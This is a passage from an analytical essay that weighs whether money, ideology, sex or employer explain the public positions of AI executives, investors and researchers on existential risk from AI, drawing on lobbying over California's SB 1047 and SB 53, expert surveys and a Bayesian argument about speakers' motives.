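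Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, thinks the warnings are motivated by share prices. He has suggested that AI companies are hiding a slowdown in their progress and want to look powerful before they sell shares to the public. He also says that Chinese and open-source developers are eroding the lead of the big American companies, which would gain time if AI development slowed, according to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering in history, and nearly all of its 5,300 employees are now millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*.

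The accusers have financial interests too. Burry's fund disclosed bets against Nvidia and the software company Palantir in November 2025. That month the New York Times reported that Sacks still had stakes in more than 400 companies with some connection to AI, although his spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) reports that LeCun told people not to listen to CEOs because they have a vested interest in making their products seem powerful. But his startup, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 on the view that the language models OpenAI and Anthropic sell are a dead end.

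### The replies

Amodei answered Sacks within a week. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), he wrote that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers and that the California law Anthropic had supported exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. According to The Decoder, he also stressed that Anthropic hires experts from both parties and does no business with firms linked to the Chinese state.

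The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about startups, because an exempt company has no compliance costs. It does not answer LeCun's complaint about open-weight models. Amodei said in July 2026 that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". But he told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that once a company releases a model in this way, controlling it is "entirely out of your hands". If a law required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, nobody could comply after publishing the weights, even if the law did not mention open weights. So LeCun could have reason to worry even if Amodei's denial is true.

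Some journalists who have followed Anthropic for years think its leaders are sincere. Albergotti (2025) concludes in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* agrees, and argues that sincerity has helped the business because the best researchers like working for a company that supports regulation. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepts that the staff are genuinely worried but still calls the company hypocritical, because building AI itself makes it seem acceptable for anyone to do so.

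The critics also contradict one another. Burry thinks the warnings raise valuations, but LeCun told Forlini that they are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". LeCun has contradicted himself as well. In June 2025 he said that Amodei was either dishonest or suffering from a superiority complex, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. In October 2026 he called Amodei deluded but honest, according to Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*. If LeCun was right in October that Amodei believes what he says, he was probably wrong in November, when he described the warnings as a plan to outlaw open models.

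### Do positions follow business models?

If money determined people's positions, each speaker would take the position that paid best and change it when another began to pay better. People with little money at stake would also disagree much less than executives do. The table compares some of the best-known speakers.

| Business | Speaker | What would pay | Position | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
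| Chips | Huang (Nvidia) | Fast development by everyone | No slowdown | Yes |
| Closed models | Amodei (Anthropic), Altman (OpenAI) | Rules that burden smaller or open rivals | Limits set by law | Partly, since the limits would bind them too |
| Closed models, behind the leaders | Musk (xAI) | A pause for the leaders | Coordinated slowdown | Yes, but he wanted one before he had an AI company to run |
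| Open-weight models and advertising | Zuckerberg (Meta) | Freedom to release models | No coordinated slowdown | Yes |
| Alternative to language models | LeCun (AMI Labs) | Doubts about language models | No existential threat | Yes, but he said so before he founded it |
| Investment in Anthropic | Tallinn | Anthropic's growth | Halt to training | No |
| Job at Meta | Wang | Meta's growth | People might lose control | No |
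| No AI company | Hinton, Russell | Nothing obvious | Serious threat | Does not apply |
| No AI company | Narayanan, Kapoor | Nothing obvious | Threat doubtful | Does not apply |

Financial motives fit Huang's position best, because a slowdown would probably reduce orders for Nvidia's chips regardless of who is right about the danger. The closed-model companies are a poor test of this explanation because almost anything they said would fit it. If Amodei had called AI perfectly safe, critics could have said he wanted to reassure customers and avoid regulation.

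Burry's argument has this weakness. In September 2026 Altman ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public that year, saying that safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment". If frightening warnings raise valuations, that was a strange time to wait. Burry thought the delay was self-serving too, because it gave OpenAI more time and made its technology seem even more powerful. If listing and not listing both confirm the theory, neither is evidence for it. (Nor was the delay much of a sacrifice. OpenAI's finance chief had told employees the month before that a listing was likely in 2027 or sooner, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI rules out IPO this year*.)

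HK01's *AI末日論｜「大空頭」炮轟AI巨頭！嘴喊人類存亡 心裏是估值算盤* reports that he saw the talk of extinction as cover for the companies' falling growth. This claim is easier to check, at least for sales. It does not fit Anthropic's expected second-quarter revenue, which was up 130%.

Financial interests aren't needed to produce the disagreement, though they may well affect which views executives express and how forcefully. The last two rows of the table matter most here. Hinton and Russell disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about as much as Amodei disagrees with Huang, although none of the first four runs an AI company. Hinton was an early investor in Cohere, which sells language models, so his warnings do little to help his investments. The sceptical and worried participants in the 2023 forecasting study were just as far apart.

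People who don't have an AI company can still have a stake in the debate. Fortune (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, gets money from the Gates Foundation and from funders concerned with existential risk, such as Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute. Those funders would presumably lose interest if he decided the danger was imaginary. But he was already worried when he founded LawZero in 2025, so its funding cannot have caused the worry.

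Amodei, then at Google, wrote with Paul Christiano and others about accidents in AI systems in 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic. His fear may therefore have led him to choose his business, rather than the other way round. Sceptics' views may also have influenced their choice of work, since someone who thought AI might kill everyone would be less likely to spend a career selling AI chips.

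LeCun's change of employer comes closest to a natural experiment. In June 2023, when he worked at Meta, he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He has since left and has not changed his mind, but his opinion was useful in both jobs, which weakens the test. At Meta it helped to defend open-weight models, and at AMI Labs it fits his claim that language models are a dead end. His 2019 article is better evidence. He published it more than three years before Meta released its first Llama model, so the open-weight business did not give him the idea, though he was already working for a company that used AI everywhere.

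### People who gave something up

Some people's warnings about AI are hard to explain only by a desire to get rich. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his equity vested and two months before the company went public. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected the refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed, turned down nearly $1 million rather than agree not to criticize the company, NDTV reports.

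Money explains some of these warnings more easily than others. Aschenbrenner later published a long forecast of superintelligence and started an investment fund based on it, which managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025. His warnings have probably earned him far more than he gave up. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, objects that Coxon's warning looked spontaneous although a communications firm was seeking interviews for him. The firm's involvement shows only that Coxon wanted people to hear him. Wilcox also treats the episode as part of a campaign that benefits Anthropic, which is odd given that Coxon accused the company of gambling with people's lives.

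Giving up money is good evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. Anyone who disagreed with Coxon had no reason to resign, and nearly everyone who stayed at Anthropic became rich.

Companies have also paused their own work, as OpenAI did in September 2026 and Anthropic did when it postponed training its next model. A company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would not do this. But Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* notes that slower development could save Anthropic some of the billions it spends on training, though it could also let rivals catch up. If all the companies paused together, each would save money without falling behind.

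Sacks therefore told the companies to slow down on their own and stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he objected to any suspension of competition law "so you can form a cartel". He has a point, because a cartel would want an agreement to release better products less often. But people who feared a race that no company could leave on its own would want the same agreement. Its details could distinguish the two motives. A cartel would want its members to set the pace and would have little use for outside evaluators, whereas Amodei has offered to let evaluators into Anthropic whatever its competitors do.

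### SB 1047 and what companies have backed since

Companies' lobbying is better evidence of what they want than their essays, because complying with a law would cost them money. The first big test was California's SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage.

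OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, though the leading closed-model companies should have welcomed it if they wanted regulation to keep out competitors. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the bill, and Amodei then told the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Meta opposed it, as expected given its open-weight business, and so did LeCun, according to Longterm Wiki's *Yann LeCun*. Musk supported it even though it would have covered xAI. Hinton, Bengio and Russell also supported it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

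Only one of the three leading closed-model companies behaved as the capture theory predicts, and without much enthusiasm. The $100 million threshold would also have exempted almost every startup.

The companies stayed divided in 2025. In March, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. When Congress considered banning such laws for ten years, Anthropic called the proposal "too blunt", and after it failed the company endorsed a new California bill, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Newsom signed the bill, SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047 that mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that campaigns against strict state rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.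 Rival closed-model companies were thus paying to defeat each other's favoured politicians, which is hard to reconcile with a joint plan to capture the regulators.

By June 2026 Anthropic wanted governments to regulate leading models at least as seriously as cars, aeroplanes and drugs. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported. OpenAI may have changed its position because of the Hugging Face attack, but its request is also consistent with its 2024 objection that the rules should be federal. Whatever it thinks about the risk of extinction, a company that expects regulation may prefer one national law to fifty state laws.

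The accusation of regulatory capture is more plausible against a bill that began circulating in Congress in October 2026. Sacks says that Anthropic wrote it and that it would treat any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That is a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. An Nvidia H100 chip running at about 40% of its rated speed performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so reaching 10<sup>25</sup> would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost around $14 million at $2 an hour. Many startups can afford that, and the price will fall. Sacks's objection that the bill reaches beyond big tech companies is therefore sound unless the bill also has a minimum for spending or revenue. But the threshold alone is not evidence of a plot, because the European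 Union uses the same one in its AI Act.

### Does effective altruism explain the worry?

LeCun also offers an ideological explanation. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", and that he meant the effective altruism movement. He called it "super toxic" and blamed it for "paranoia" in AI laboratories. He mentioned Amodei's family as evidence against him. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its employees hold a wide range of views.

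Many of Anthropic's founding staff did sympathize with effective altruism, and Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in the company, is also Open Philanthropy's main donor. Wilcox notes that Moskovitz's philanthropy helps fund a centre that places journalists who cover AI in newsrooms. But Karnofsky's history does not fit LeCun's argument well, because belonging to the movement was not enough to convince him of the danger. In 2012, when he was already prominent among the movement's founders, he published a long criticism of Yudkowsky's institute and advised donors not to support it. He decided only some years later that the danger deserved a lot of money.

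The movement is also too young and too small to explain most of the concern. It got its name in 2011, half a century after Turing and Wiener gave their warnings. Hinton and Russell did not get their arguments from it, and most of the thousands of researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10% in AI Impacts' surveys had not thought about the subject a great deal.

Effective altruism probably helps explain why worried people in the laboratories agree so closely. They often read the same essays, went to the same conferences and applied to the same funders, so if ten of them each put the risk at 20%, those are not ten independent estimates. The same is true of the concerned group in the 2023 forecasting study, which the organizers recruited largely from the movement. LeCun's critics could make a similar point about engineers who share his enthusiasm for open source.

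He also has a political ideal. He told an interviewer that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger" because AI will supply so much of what people read and hear, TVW reports. That view is compatible with thinking that extinction is possible. But a person who fears central control most will notice the faults in every proposal for a regulator, much as someone who fears extinction will notice the faults in open-weight models.

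### Optimism, markets and China

When Zuckerberg criticized the doomsday scenarios in 2017, he began by saying "I am optimistic", which he presented as a general attitude to building things. That optimism may well partly explain his position, but pessimism about technology does not explain the position of people on the other side. Musk has predicted for years that fully self-driving cars and a city on Mars were coming soon. Amodei, whose father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later, has said that it makes him angry when people call him a doomer, and he wrote a long essay in 2024 about the diseases AI might cure.

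Faith in markets explains the disagreement over policy better than the disagreement over danger. Zuckerberg trusts customers to punish bad products, and Sacks trusts product liability, while Amodei wants something like bank supervision. Sacks's distrust of regulators affects what he wants done about the danger, but in May 2025 he called a superintelligence growing beyond human control a legitimate concern. He also said Anthropic had exaggerated it. Musk complains about regulators in nearly every other industry he works in, but he asked for one in AI.

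Views on China do not separate the two sides either, since people who consider it a dangerous rival can disagree about whether to slow AI down. Sacks told CBS that China would "race ahead" if America paused. Amodei is at least as hostile to the Chinese government as Sacks, and has compared exporting advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Huang, who is calm about AI, wants to sell chips there.

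### Employer, sex and party

Surveys can show how much an employer or a political party usually matters, which anecdotes about famous people cannot, though few surveys ask about extinction. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,013 American AI experts drawn from lists of authors and speakers at AI conferences. Among those who worked at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those who worked for companies.

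That gap is in the direction the interest explanation predicts, but it is not large. In a group with equal numbers of academics and company employees, guessing that every academic distrusted the companies and every employee trusted them would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of the gap must also come from people's choice of job, because an expert who distrusts AI companies is less likely to join one.

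Sex made a bigger difference than employer. Pew found that 63% of the male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 36% of the women. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, an older survey by Julian Michael and colleagues, asked 480 researchers in natural language processing in 2022 about something closer to an existential threat. Overall, 36% thought that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and among the women the figure was 46%. Hardly anyone in the public dispute offers sex as an explanation for what people believe, which suggests that the disputants choose explanations partly for their usefulness in an argument.

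Among ordinary Americans, Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI in 2025. In a Pew survey of about 5,000 adults that June, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The question covered every kind of worry, not only the threat to human existence, and politicians' positions may have divided the parties since then.

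None of these surveys measured personality, but the 2022 forecasting tournament provides a hint because it covered several dangers. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI at about eight times the superforecasters' figure, and the median nuclear expert put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at about seven times the superforecasters' figure (0.55% against 0.074%). Anxious people may choose to study disasters, or studying a disaster may teach people how it could happen. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by measuring students' general anxiety and views on AI before they specialize, and again a few years later.

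### Why a motive does not settle the question

People can profit from warning about a real danger, as fire insurance sellers do when their customers worry about fire. Suppose a leaked email proved that Amodei had exaggerated the danger of AI to raise Anthropic's share price. People would have good reason to stop trusting his word, but superintelligence would be no easier to control.

Bayes' rule shows how much a speaker's motive should matter. A listener might put the chance that advanced AI is dangerous at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and think the speaker is in a position to know something about it. The percentages in this example are only illustrations.

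| Speaker | Would warn if AI is dangerous | Would warn if it is not | Listener's estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses money by warning | 30% | 5% | 40% |
| Gains somewhat by warning | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Would warn whatever the facts | 100% | 100% | 10% |

At worst, a speaker would have given the same warning whatever the facts. Proving this moves the listener from the second row to the third, so her estimate falls from 14% back to 10%. It should not fall any further, because such a warning is not evidence either way. Likewise, if Huang would call AI safe whatever the facts, his reassurance should neither lower nor raise her estimate.

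Tobacco companies had an obvious motive to deny that smoking causes cancer, and they did so for decades. Researchers showed that the companies were wrong by comparing how many smokers and non-smokers died of lung cancer, and the result would have been the same if the companies had been sincere.
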